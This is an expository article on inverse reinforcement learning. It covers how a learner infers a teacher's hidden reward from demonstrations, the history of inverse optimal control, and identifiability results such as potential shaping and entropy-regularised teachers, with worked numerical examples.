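# Inferring a teacher's hidden objective from demonstrations

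## What does it mean to infer an objective from demonstrations?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent, called the teacher, is trying to achieve by watching what it does. The teacher can be a person, a robot or a program. The system that watches, called the learner, observes the teacher's movements and choices but not the objective behind them.

Suppose a teacher reaches for a cup, and the hand travels in a wide curve instead of a straight line. The curve may be part of the goal, if the teacher cares about coming at the cup from the handle's side. It may be a detour round something outside the camera's view, say a hot kettle. Or it may be a habit that the teacher has never thought about. All three would leave the same recording. Take the kettle away, though, and a teacher who was avoiding it will reach straight, while the other two go on curving. Those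 two differ only in what they would accept from somebody else: the teacher with the habit would not mind a robot that went straight, and the teacher who cared about the handle would. (Robot builders have often hedged, rewarding the robot partly for getting the cup and partly for tracing the teacher's path.)

### States, actions and rewards

Most work on the problem describes the teacher's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice. At each step the world is in some state $s$, which in the cup example is the position and speed of the arm and the position of everything on the table. The teacher picks an action $a$, such as a small push of the arm to the left. The dynamics $P(s'\mid s,a)$ give the probability that the next state is $s'$, and "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A reward function $R(s,a,s')$ assigns a number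 to each step, and the teacher tries to make the total large over time. Control engineers usually use a cost instead, which is reward with the sign reversed, so the agent tries to keep it small. The word "objective" covers both.

Later rewards count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward that lies $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma=0.9$ a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of its face value now. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there onward:

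$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

It helps to have a value for single actions too. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the total an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now and acts as well as possible afterwards. This function satisfies a recursion named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

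Exactly one function satisfies the equation, even though the function appears on both sides. An agent can find it by starting from any guess and repeatedly substituting the result back into the equation.

Many papers let the reward depend only on the state and action, not the next state $s'$, mostly for convenience. Skalse (2025) explains in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that averaging $R(s,a,s')$ over the possible next states produces a reward on state and action that gives each policy the same value as before. But the two rewards are equivalent only under the dynamics used to compute the average, so the choice matters once the dynamics change.

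Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function $R$ from a policy $\pi$, or more often from a finite set of recordings of that policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds a good $\pi$ for a given $R$.

### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

A learner can imitate a teacher without inferring an objective. In behavioural cloning, it treats the demonstrations as state-action pairs and uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the action from the state. This doesn't require assuming that the teacher acted well, or for any reason. McGill University's lecture slides (2024) highlight two early successes: ALVINN, the neural network with which Dean Pomerleau steered a van in the late 1980s, and a 1992 program by Sammut and colleagues that learned to fly in a flight simulator. ALVINN also exposed a weakness of the method. Human drivers seldom stray far from the road, so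 their recordings held hardly any examples from which the network could learn to steer back after drifting.

Inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward and then plans or trains against it, which usually means solving a hard planning problem, often many times. People accept the extra computation mainly because settings change. A reaching motion learned by cloning is specific to one arm and one table. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes the more careful claim that a learned reward can be used unchanged where learner and teacher share an environment and goals, and remains a useful basis where these differ mildly, for instance where the learner's world has some extra states. This claim is safer because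 a reward can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still mislead in other settings.

Economists infer preferences for much the same reason. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that even a perfect record of what Danes did under it could not have shown by itself what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the old tax and computed how owners with those preferences would behave under other rates. They found that combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

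Sometimes the only difficulty is that nobody can write the reward down. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), give the example of a driver, who trades off many things at once and would struggle to give each its exact weight. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of addresses the same difficulty in Google Maps. Engineers used 110 million trips to infer how users weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model they fitted had 360 million parameters, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

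A learner that knows the reward can also outperform the teacher. Copying a clumsy reach reproduces the clumsiness, but a learner that knows what the reach was for can do it better if it has a steadier arm or plans further ahead. Chess gives an idea of how much better a learner can get when the reward is already known. The reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and programs that trained on it by playing against themselves surpassed the best human players long ago. A learner working from demonstrations must first decide which parts of the teacher's behaviour were intended and which were clumsy.

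Some people want to learn the reward for its own sake. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, mentions labour economists who watch workers choose between job offers, and health researchers who want to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit. Biologists have used the same methods on animals. Skalse points out that for imitation it hardly matters whether the inferred preferences are the teacher's real ones, as long as they help the learner imitate. For someone who wants to know what a person values, only that accuracy matters, so a method can succeed at one goal and fail at the other.

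### Two model teachers

Behaviour is evidence about an objective only if the learner assumes some link between them. Somebody who reaches for a cup might want the cup, or might want to keep away from it and be remarkably bad at keeping away. The learner's assumption about how the teacher's reward produces the teacher's behaviour is the behavioural model. With the dynamics and discount factor fixed, it works like a function $f$ that turns a reward into a policy, and the learner's job is to run it backwards. Usually many rewards lead to the same policy. The feasible set contains all of them:

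$$\mathcal{F}(\pi)=\{R : f(R)=\pi\}.$$

The reward is identifiable if all rewards in the feasible set differ only by harmless changes, such as an added constant. More recordings of the same teacher in the same setting help the learner estimate $\pi$, but once the learner knows $\pi$ exactly, further recordings don't shrink the feasible set.

The simplest behavioural model is a perfectly optimal teacher, who always takes an action with the highest $Q^*(s,a)$. When several actions tie, the teacher may choose among them in any way, so one reward can have many optimal policies, and $\mathcal{F}(\pi)$ is the set of rewards for which $\pi$ is one of them. The model is very sensitive to mistakes. If the teacher's hand wobbles once, the learner must rule out every reward under which a wobble is even slightly worse than a steady movement. Rawat and Rust describe the same problem in economic data,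 where people in the same observed state make different choices, which a model with one best action per state cannot explain.

The usual repair is an entropy-regularised teacher, who trades reward against randomness. This teacher maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\alpha H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big],\qquad H(q)=\sum_a q_a\log\frac{1}{q_a}.$$

Here $q_a$ is the probability of action $a$ in the state at hand. The entropy $H$ is zero when the teacher always does the same thing in a state and largest when all actions are equally likely. The weight $\alpha>0$ fixes how much the teacher will give up for it. To see what follows, take a single state in which the actions have values $Q_a$, and choose probabilities $q_a$ to maximise $\sum_a q_aQ_a+\alpha H(q)$. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier $\eta$ to keep the probabilities summing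 to one, gives $Q_a-\alpha\log q_a-\alpha-\eta=0$, so $q_a$ is proportional to $e^{Q_a/\alpha}$. Put these probabilities back in and the best attainable total is $\alpha\log\sum_a e^{Q_a/\alpha}$, a smoothed version of the maximum. Over many steps the smoothed maximum replaces the ordinary one in Bellman's recursion, and the teacher's policy is the softmax of the result:

$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q_{\text{soft}}(s',a')/\alpha}\Big],\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a')/\alpha}}.$$

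Say that a straight reach has soft value 10 and a curved one 9. With $\alpha=1$ the teacher goes straight 73% of the time. With $\alpha=0.25$ that rises to 98%, and with $\alpha=4$ it falls to 56%. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero the teacher becomes perfectly optimal; as it grows the choices become uniformly random. No action ever has probability zero, so one odd reach makes a candidate reward less likely without ruling it out. (A close relative, the Boltzmann-rational teacher, applies the softmax to the ordinary $Q^*$. That teacher errs now but values each action as though there would be no errors later.)

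Rawat and Rust find no obvious economic reason for a teacher to value being random. Skalse offers a partial defence: people with limited powers of thought will tend to avoid plans that fail at the first mistake, and a policy with some randomness tolerates mistakes. Economists derive the softmax differently. Their teacher always takes the best action, but each action's reward includes a shock that only the teacher can see. Kang proves that if the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with mean zero and a matching scale, the choice probabilities are identical to those of the entropy-regularised teacher. No quantity of recorded states and actions can therefore show whether a teacher's actions vary because it values randomness or because it has a new hidden reason each time. Neither account describes people accurately, and Skalse notes observable differences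 between human data and data simulated from the standard models.

### Where the question came from

Bellman himself was among the first to ask which objectives would make a given policy optimal. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and the constraints of the problem, looked for the criteria that would lead to that policy, and solved some simple cases. A year later the control theorist Rudolf Kalman gave the question its classic form. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started from a control law (a policy, in the terms used here) and set out to "find all performance indices for which this control law is optimal". He answered the question completely, but only for linear systems and control laws with constant coefficients, measurable state variables,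 a single control variable and quadratic losses. Under these conditions, a stable control law is optimal exactly when the absolute value of its return difference is at least one at every frequency, which roughly means that feedback must dampen the effect of variations in the system's components.

The restrictions matter because, if the loss function can be chosen freely, any control system counts as optimal, even an unstable one. Obermayer and Muckler (1965) observed this in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA. They also complained that engineers picked their performance indices by trial and error until the result looked good, so the true criterion was the engineer's judgement rather than the formula. They applied Kalman's question to people by taking published mathematical models of human operators and computing what those operators might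 have been optimising. The data were inconclusive, though some trends were consistent with the operators optimising something.

Control theorists call this problem inverse optimal control, but the term is no longer used consistently. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inverse optimal control looks for a function from states to actions, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward. That does not match Kalman, who started with that function and wanted to find the performance index.

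In economics, Daniel McFadden showed in 1973 how to estimate preferences from one-off choices. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), John Rust extended the approach to choices with consequences over time by modelling when Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, replaced an engine. Rust's method, the nested fixed-point algorithm, has two loops. The inner loop solves the whole planning problem for a trial set of preferences, and the outer loop adjusts the preferences until the predicted choices best match the recorded ones.

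Machine learning researchers came to the problem separately. Russell posed it in 1998, for reasons close to those above: people and animals have no visible reward function, a learner might pick up a skill by inferring the demonstrator's reward, and an observer may know which factors somebody weighs without knowing the weights. Two years later he and Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which framed the problem using Markov decision processes. They described the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and gave three algorithms, two for a learner that knows the whole policy and one for the more realistic learner that has only a finite set of recorded trajectories. In every case a large set of rewards fit, a problem they called degeneracy. The simplest of these rewards is zero everywhere, which makes anything the teacher does optimal.

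## Why does the same behaviour fit many objectives?

With unlimited demonstrations, the learner can recover the teacher's policy by counting, because the fraction of visits to state $s$ on which the teacher chose $a$ converges to $\pi(a\mid s)$. It can recover the dynamics by counting transitions in the same way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, start from this idealised case and assume that the learner also knows the behavioural model. They do so to separate the statistical problem of estimating the policy from the logical problem of inferring the reward from the policy, which is the only one left once the policy is known.

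### A teacher who never errs

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* described the feasible set exactly for an optimal teacher whose reward depends only on the state. The derivation is short, and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, gives its central step. Write the reward as a vector $R$ with one entry per state. Relabel the actions so that $a_1$ is whatever the teacher does in each state, which changes nothing but names. Let $P_a$ be the matrix whose row $s$ lists the probabilities of each next state after action $a$ in state $s$. The teacher collects the reward of its current state and then the discounted value of wherever it lands, so

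$$V=R+\gamma P_{a_1}V,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R.$$

The inverse exists because $\gamma<1$ and every row of $P_{a_1}$ sums to one. Now use optimality. A policy is optimal exactly when no other action, taken once and followed by a return to the policy, does better in any state:

$$R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_{a_1}(s,s')V(s')\;\ge\;R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_{a}(s,s')V(s')\qquad\text{for all }s,a.$$

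The reward $R(s)$ appears on both sides and cancels, and so does $\gamma$. That leaves $P_{a_1}V\ge P_aV$. Putting in the formula for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every action }a,$$

where the inequality holds entry by entry. In words, the teacher's action leads on average to places at least as valuable as any other action would.

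These inequalities are all linear in $R$, so any positive multiple of a reward that fits also fits, as does the sum of two rewards that fit. Setting $R=0$ makes the left-hand side zero for any matrices, so zero reward satisfies the condition for every policy in every environment. Any constant reward does too, because it gives all states equal value and so makes no action better than another.

A world with two states shows how many rewards can fit the same behaviour. In each state the agent can stay or switch to the other one, and the teacher always switches out of state 1 and always stays in state 2. Then $V_2=R_2/(1-\gamma)$ and $V_1=R_1+\gamma V_2$, so $V_2-V_1=R_2-R_1$. The teacher's behaviour is therefore optimal exactly when $R_2\ge R_1$, which holds for half the plane of reward pairs $(R_1,R_2)$. A teacher who slightly prefers state 2 acts the same way as one who strongly prefers it,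 because an optimal teacher's choices change only when the reward changes enough for another action to become better.

If rewards can depend on actions, even stranger objectives fit the behaviour. Cao and colleagues mention one that fits any teacher who always takes the same action in a given state: the agent gets a fixed positive reward whenever it does what the teacher would do, and nothing otherwise. (The reward has to be the same in every state. If it varied, the agent might do better by giving up a small reward to reach a state with a larger one.) This objective only restates the teacher's policy, so nothing the teacher does can be evidence against it.

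### Linear control

Kalman's version looks better behaved, because restricting the cost to a quadratic leaves few candidates. His condition is that the return difference is at least one in absolute value at every frequency, and the case of a single variable shows what this means. Let $x$ be the distance of a system from where it should be, moving according to $\dot x=mx+u$, where $u$ is the control. The teacher follows the law $u=-kx$, and the candidate costs are $\int (qx^2+ru^2)\,dt$ with $q\ge 0$ and $r>0$.

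Guess that the lowest attainable cost from $x$ is $px^2$. Minimising $qx^2+ru^2+2px(mx+u)$ over $u$ gives $u=-(p/r)x$, so $k=p/r$. The minimum must equal zero, which gives

$$\frac{q}{r}=k^2-2mk.$$

A learner who knows $m$ and measures $k$ can therefore recover only the ratio of the two weights. The return difference in this system is $1+k/(i\omega-m)$ at frequency $\omega$, and its squared magnitude is $(\omega^2+(k-m)^2)/(\omega^2+m^2)$. This is at least one exactly when $k^2-2mk\ge0$, so Kalman's frequency condition here is equivalent to $q\ge0$. When $m=1$, the system is unstable without control, and a gain of $k=3$ gives $q/r=3$. A gain of $k=1.5$ also stabilises the system, but it would require $q/r=-0.75$, meaning a cost that falls as the system strays, so no cost in Kalman's class makes this gain optimal.

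With more variables, $q$ and $r$ become matrices, and a finite task may add a cost on the final state. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) notes that multiplying all the cost matrices by the same positive number still produces the same controller. Kreindler and Jameson (1972), in *Optimality of linear control systems*, considered a wider class of costs that can include products of state and control, and found that every linear system with this simple kind of feedback is then optimal for some cost. In one variable, an example is $(u+kx)^2$, which is zero when the teacher follows the law $u=-kx$ and positive otherwise, so a cost of this form can make any gain optimal. This is the same trick as rewarding an agent for doing what the teacher does. Kalman's problem excluded this cost because of the form he allowed, and no measurement of the controller would have ruled it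 out.

### Changes to the reward that leave no trace

Some changes to a reward don't affect what a teacher does, and the easiest to see are adding a constant and rescaling. Adding $c$ to the reward at every step adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every policy, so the best policy stays best. Multiplying the reward by a positive number multiplies every value by that number, which also leaves the best policy unchanged. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the constant to background pay that the agent gets for free, and the multiplier to a choice between dollars and cents. However, the constant is harmless only if the task goes on forever or always lasts equally long. If the agent can end the task, a bonus for each step gives it a reason to prolong the task. Similarly, scale doesn't affect an optimal teacher's behaviour, but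 an entropy-regularised teacher weighs reward against randomness at a fixed rate, so doubling its reward makes its behaviour visibly more consistent. If the learner doesn't know that rate, it still can't determine the scale.

Potential shaping is less obvious and matters much more. Pick any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

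Along any path, the added terms cancel in pairs. After $T$ steps they come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because each $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ appears once with a plus sign and once, a step later, with a minus sign. As $T$ grows, $\gamma^T$ shrinks to nothing and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. It depends on where the agent started, which no action can alter.

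In the earlier example of the hand reaching for a cup, with $\gamma=0.9$, let $\Phi$ be 5 when the hand is close to the cup and 0 elsewhere. Shaping then adds 4.5 to the reward when the hand comes close, subtracts 0.5 for every further step it stays there, and subtracts 5 when it leaves. The discounted sum of these changes is zero whether the hand comes close and stays or comes close and leaves. The teacher will therefore reach just as it did before, even though the shaped reward seems to show strong and rather odd preferences about being near the cup.

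This construction comes from work on making robots learn faster, where engineers add hints to a reward and want to be sure that the hints don't change the goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the 1999 paper that introduced it, proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy. It also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from positive rescaling, can make a suboptimal policy look best unless one assumes something further about the environment. A constant shift is shaping with the same $\Phi$ everywhere. For tasks that end, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) requires the potential to be zero in the final states, because otherwise the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ would remain and the agent could influence it. This requirement also rules out the constant shift in those tasks,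 which is the dawdling problem again.

When actions have uncertain results, reward can also be moved between the possible next states without changing behaviour. Suppose a certain push knocks the cup over one time in ten. A teacher who loses 10 whenever the cup falls expects to lose 1 per push. A teacher who dislikes the push itself and loses 1 each time, whatever happens to the cup, will push equally often. Skalse and colleagues call such a change $S'$-redistribution. It may alter $R(s,a,s')$ in any way that keeps the average over next states the same for each state and action. Transitions with probability zero don't enter the average, so their rewards can take any value. Cao and colleagues write the reward as a function of state and action only, which hides this ambiguity but doesn't remove it. A heavier cup that never falls would separate the two teachers, because only the second would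 still lose 1 per push.

Lastly, the recordings partly constrain the rewards of states that the teacher could have reached but never visited. A teacher who never opens the cupboard has shown that nothing in it is worth the trip, which sets an upper limit on the cupboard's reward but no lower limit. Amin and Singh handle this case by keeping every reward function for which the policy can be extended to the unvisited states and be optimal overall. States that are unreachable from the starting point constrain nothing, and theorists usually delete them from the model.

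### Differences of units and differences of substance

Amin and Singh divide this ambiguity into two kinds, *representational* and *experimental*. Representational ambiguity is between behaviourally equivalent rewards, which lead to the same optimal policies in every environment that one could build on the same states, with any actions, dynamics and discount factor. For rewards that depend only on the state, Amin and Singh prove that two rewards are equivalent exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. For example, $(1,2,3,4)$ and $(0,\tfrac13,\tfrac23,1)$ are equivalent, and it is convenient to rescale every reward so that its lowest entry is 0 and its highest is 1. Experimental ambiguity remains when the teacher's behaviour in the given environment fits rewards that would have different optimal policies in some other environment.

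In the two-state world above, the only experimental ambiguity comes from the constant reward, because every other candidate with $R_2\ge R_1$ rescales to $(0,1)$. There is more ambiguity in a world with three rooms, each one step from the others, where the teacher always walks to room 3 and stays there. Ng and Russell's condition then reduces to $R_3\ge R_1$ and $R_3\ge R_2$. After rescaling, room 3 has reward 1 and the worse of the other two has reward 0, but the learner can't tell which of them is worse, or how close the better one comes to room 3. If somebody locked room 3, the teacher's next choice would show which of the other rooms it preferred.

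Amin and Singh group the constant reward with the representational cases because a teacher who gets the same reward whatever happens may do anything, including exactly what a teacher with real preferences would do. An algorithm that always identified indifferent teachers would therefore misclassify some teachers who weren't indifferent. So they require an algorithm to succeed only when the true reward is not constant, and accept any answer when it is.

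Potential shaping is hard to classify in this scheme. It hardly arises there, because the scheme covers only rewards that depend on the state alone, and a shaped reward usually depends on the action or the next state. If rewards can depend on the next state, no change of dynamics will ever expose the shaping as long as the discount factor stays the same, so it looks representational. But if the discount factor changes, the shaping terms from successive steps no longer cancel.

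### One free number per state

An optimal teacher shows only which action is best, while the choice frequencies of an entropy-regularised teacher also show how much better it is than the others. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly what this extra information reveals about the reward. They write $f(s,a)$ for the reward and $\lambda$ for the weight on entropy (the $\alpha$ of the previous section).

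Start from the softmax rule. Let $v(s)$ be the teacher's value in state $s$, entropy included, which is the smoothed maximum $\lambda\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$. Dividing by the sum in the softmax is the same as subtracting $v(s)$ in the exponent, so

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-v(s)}{\lambda}\Big),\qquad Q(s,a)=f(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')].$$

Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

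$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')]+v(s).$$

So any reward that explains the policy has this form, with $v$ as its value function. The surprising half of the theorem is the converse. Choose *any* function $v$ whatever, and define $f$ by the formula. Then $f(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$, and the smoothed maximum of the right-hand side over actions is

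$$\lambda\log\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,e^{v(s)/\lambda}=v(s)+\lambda\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=v(s),$$

since the probabilities sum to one. The chosen $v$ therefore solves the smoothed Bellman equation for $f$. That equation has only one solution, so $v$ really is the value function, and the softmax rule returns the policy $\pi$ that the learner observed. For each choice of $v$ there is exactly one reward, and all of them produce the same behaviour.

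Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries. The policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. This leaves $n$ free numbers, one per state, which are the values $v(s)$.

The same behaviour fits many objectives because a policy depends only on comparisons between actions in the same state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains this using the softmax, where raising the scores of all the actions in a state by the same amount leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The learner can tell how much better one action is than another, but not how much of that advantage comes immediately and how much comes later from reaching a better state.

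Two rewards built from different choices of $v$ differ by potential shaping, averaged over the next state. So when the reward is a function of state and action, this teacher's behaviour determines it up to such shaping. Kang traces this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in a 2002 paper for teachers with hidden shocks to their rewards, nearly two decades before Cao and colleagues.

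The simplest choice is $v=0$ in every state, which gives $f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$. This reward is higher for actions the teacher takes more often, and it doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* uses it as the standard representative of the family. Cao and colleagues point out that many inference methods tacitly assume something equivalent, and so treat the teacher as if it never looked beyond the next step. This doesn't harm the imitation, but it means the resulting rewards can't be relied on to show what the teacher wants.

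### Two rewards for one teacher

Go back to the world with two states, where the agent can stay or switch. Let $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$. This time the teacher is entropy-regularised. It switches out of state 1 with probability 0.9 and stays in state 2 with probability 0.9. There are four rewards to find and two free numbers, $v(1)$ and $v(2)$. Here are the rewards for two choices of $v$:

| State | Action | Probability | Reward if $v=(0,0)$ | Reward if $v=(0,10)$ |
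|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | switch | 0.9 | −0.105 | −9.105 |
| 1 | stay | 0.1 | −2.303 | −2.303 |
| 2 | stay | 0.9 | −0.105 | 0.895 |
| 2 | switch | 0.1 | −2.303 | 7.697 |

With $v=(0,0)$, the teacher's usual action has the higher reward in both states of the table, as one would expect. With $v=(0,10)$, it has the lower reward in both states. In state 1, the reward is $-9.105$ for switching and $-2.303$ for staying, yet the teacher switches nine times in ten. In state 2, the teacher usually stays, even though the reward is $0.895$ for staying and $7.697$ for leaving.

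The value of the next state makes up for the difference in rewards. In state 1, switching leads to a state worth 10, discounted to 9, so its total is $-9.105+9=-0.105$. Staying leads back to state 1, which is worth 0, so its total is $-2.303$. Both totals are the same as with $v=(0,0)$. In state 2, the total is $0.895+9=9.895$ for staying and $7.697$ for switching. Both are exactly 10 higher than with $v=(0,0)$, so the gap between them is still 2.197, the logarithm of $0.9/0.1$. In both states, the softmax turns this gap into probabilities of 90% and 10%.

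We can read the numbers as two explanations of the same teacher's behaviour. In one, the teacher likes both moving to state 2 and staying there. In the other, it hates the move but makes it because of what state 2 is worth later. In this world, with this discount factor, no recording of the teacher's behaviour would help us tell which explanation is right.

However, scaling the rewards now changes the teacher's behaviour in a way the learner can detect. If all four rewards in the $v=(0,0)$ column were doubled with $\lambda=1$ unchanged, the gap would double to 4.394 and the teacher would take its usual action 98.8% of the time.

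Outside knowledge can settle which reward the teacher has. Suppose the learner is told that the reward depends only on the state. Then switching and staying must have equal rewards in state 1, which forces $0.9\,(v(2)-v(1))=2.197$, so $v(2)$ exceeds $v(1)$ by 2.441. State 2 gives the same gap. The reward is therefore −2.303 in state 1 and 0.139 in state 2, up to a constant. Kang's general rule is that this works when, under the given dynamics, only a constant potential produces a shaping term that is the same for every action. The demonstrations can also reveal that what the learner was told is false. If the teacher had stayed in state 2 only 60% of the time, the two states would have given different gaps, and no reward on states alone would have fitted. Finding one that fits, as here, doesn't establish that the teacher is indifferent to moving.

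### The complete list for three kinds of teacher

Cao and colleagues let the reward depend on state and action. Skalse and Alessandro Abate let it depend on the next state too. They found the full set of reward changes that leave behaviour unchanged for each of three teachers: the optimal teacher, the entropy-regularised teacher (which they call a maximum-causal-entropy teacher) and the Boltzmann-rational teacher, who applies the softmax to the ordinary optimal values $Q^*$.

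For the Boltzmann-rational teacher and the maximum-causal-entropy teacher the answer is the same. Two rewards produce the same policy if and only if one can get from one to the other by potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution. Nothing else is invisible, and everything on that short list is. The agreement is less of a coincidence than it seems. If the learner knows the temperature, a Boltzmann-rational teacher's probabilities give away how far each action falls short of the best one, and what they leave out is again the value of each state. The analogue of Cao and colleagues' formula is

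$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\max_b\pi(b\mid s)}-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')]+v(s),$$

with $v$ free as before. So the two feasible sets have the same shape, but they need not contain the same rewards. A learner that assumes the wrong one of these teachers will usually end up in the wrong set, even if its data are perfect.

An optimal teacher leaves much more open. Skalse's theorem states that a reward $R_2$ has the same optimal actions as $R_1$ if and only if there is a function $\psi$ of the state with

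$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R_2(s,a,s')+\gamma\psi(s')\big]\le\psi(s),$$

and equality for exactly those actions that are optimal under $R_1$. Here $\psi$ is the optimal value function of the new reward. One may choose it freely, set the average reward of the best actions to match, and then push the other actions down by any amount.

In the two-state world, suppose $\psi=(0,10)$ and the teacher always switches out of state 1 and always stays in state 2. Switching from state 1 must then have reward −9, and staying in state 2 must have reward 1. Staying in state 1 can have any reward below 0, and switching from state 2 can have any reward below 10. For the same $\psi$, the entropy-regularised teacher of the last example has rewards of exactly −2.303 and 7.697 for these last two actions, because it occasionally takes them and how often it does so determines their rewards. In general, if every state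 has a single best action, an optimal teacher's feasible set has as many dimensions as there are rewards to find, so the policy restricts the rewards to a region but doesn't reduce the number of unknowns.

The theorem assumes a teacher who takes *every* optimal action some of the time. This assumption determines whether a learner can rule out zero reward, the most famous degenerate solution. Under zero reward every action is optimal, so such a teacher would spread its choices over all of them, and a learner that sees it always switch out of state 1 can rule zero reward out. Ng and Russell's condition allows ties to be broken in any way, so it can never exclude zero reward.

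Skalse and colleagues note that if two rewards give the same result at one step of a computation, nothing computed from that result can distinguish them. Computing action values from a full reward $R(s,a,s')$ averages over next states, so redistribution has no effect on the values. The softmax policy depends only on the differences between action values in each state, so shaping has no effect on it either. A policy that simply picks the best action also loses the sizes of those differences, which can leave the ranking of other policies undetermined. Skalse shows that, except in a world with one state and two actions, there are always two rewards that share their optimal policies but rank two other policies differently. By contrast, for the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy teachers, all the rewards in a feasible set rank every policy the same way, at least while the dynamics and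 the discount factor don't change.

### Continuous worlds

These theorems assume finite sets of states and actions, but a robot arm's positions, speeds and forces are continuous. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result for entropy-regularised teachers to Borel spaces, which include both finite and continuous cases. It covers tasks of fixed length, with rewards that depend on state and action and may change from step to step. Potential shaping still leaves the teacher's behaviour unchanged, and the only other reward changes that do so are confined to situations the teacher reaches with probability zero.

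In a finite world, a place has probability zero only if the teacher never goes there. In a continuous world, a single point in the middle of the teacher's usual path can also have probability zero. A hand that moves with some randomness has no chance of passing through one exact point, so a reward of a million there would never affect anything. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore separate two cases. Rewards that produce the same formula for the policy at every point differ by shaping alone. But a learner has only recordings, and rewards that merely produce the same distribution of recordings may also differ on sets of probability zero.

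They also give a test for whether an added bonus is invisible. The test ignores the original reward and calculates what the bonus alone would be worth from each point on if the teacher kept the same policy. The bonus is invisible exactly when, in each state, all the actions the teacher takes are worth the same by this measure.

Roboticists usually build a reward as a weighted sum of features, such as speed, effort and distance from the goal, and then infer the weights. Some combinations of features may amount to shaping, and then no behaviour can reveal the corresponding combination of weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the changes to the weights that leave behaviour the same don't depend on the true weights, so in principle one could work them out from the features and the dynamics before seeing any demonstrations. The two-state world, which runs forever rather than for a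 fixed number of steps, allows such a change. Suppose the reward has one weight for being in state 2 now and another for being there at the next step. Lowering the first weight by 10 and raising the second by 9 adds exactly a shaping term with a potential of 10 in state 2. The teacher behaves as before, so a learner using those two features could not tell how the weight is divided between them.

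## When is the ambiguity harmless, and when is it costly?

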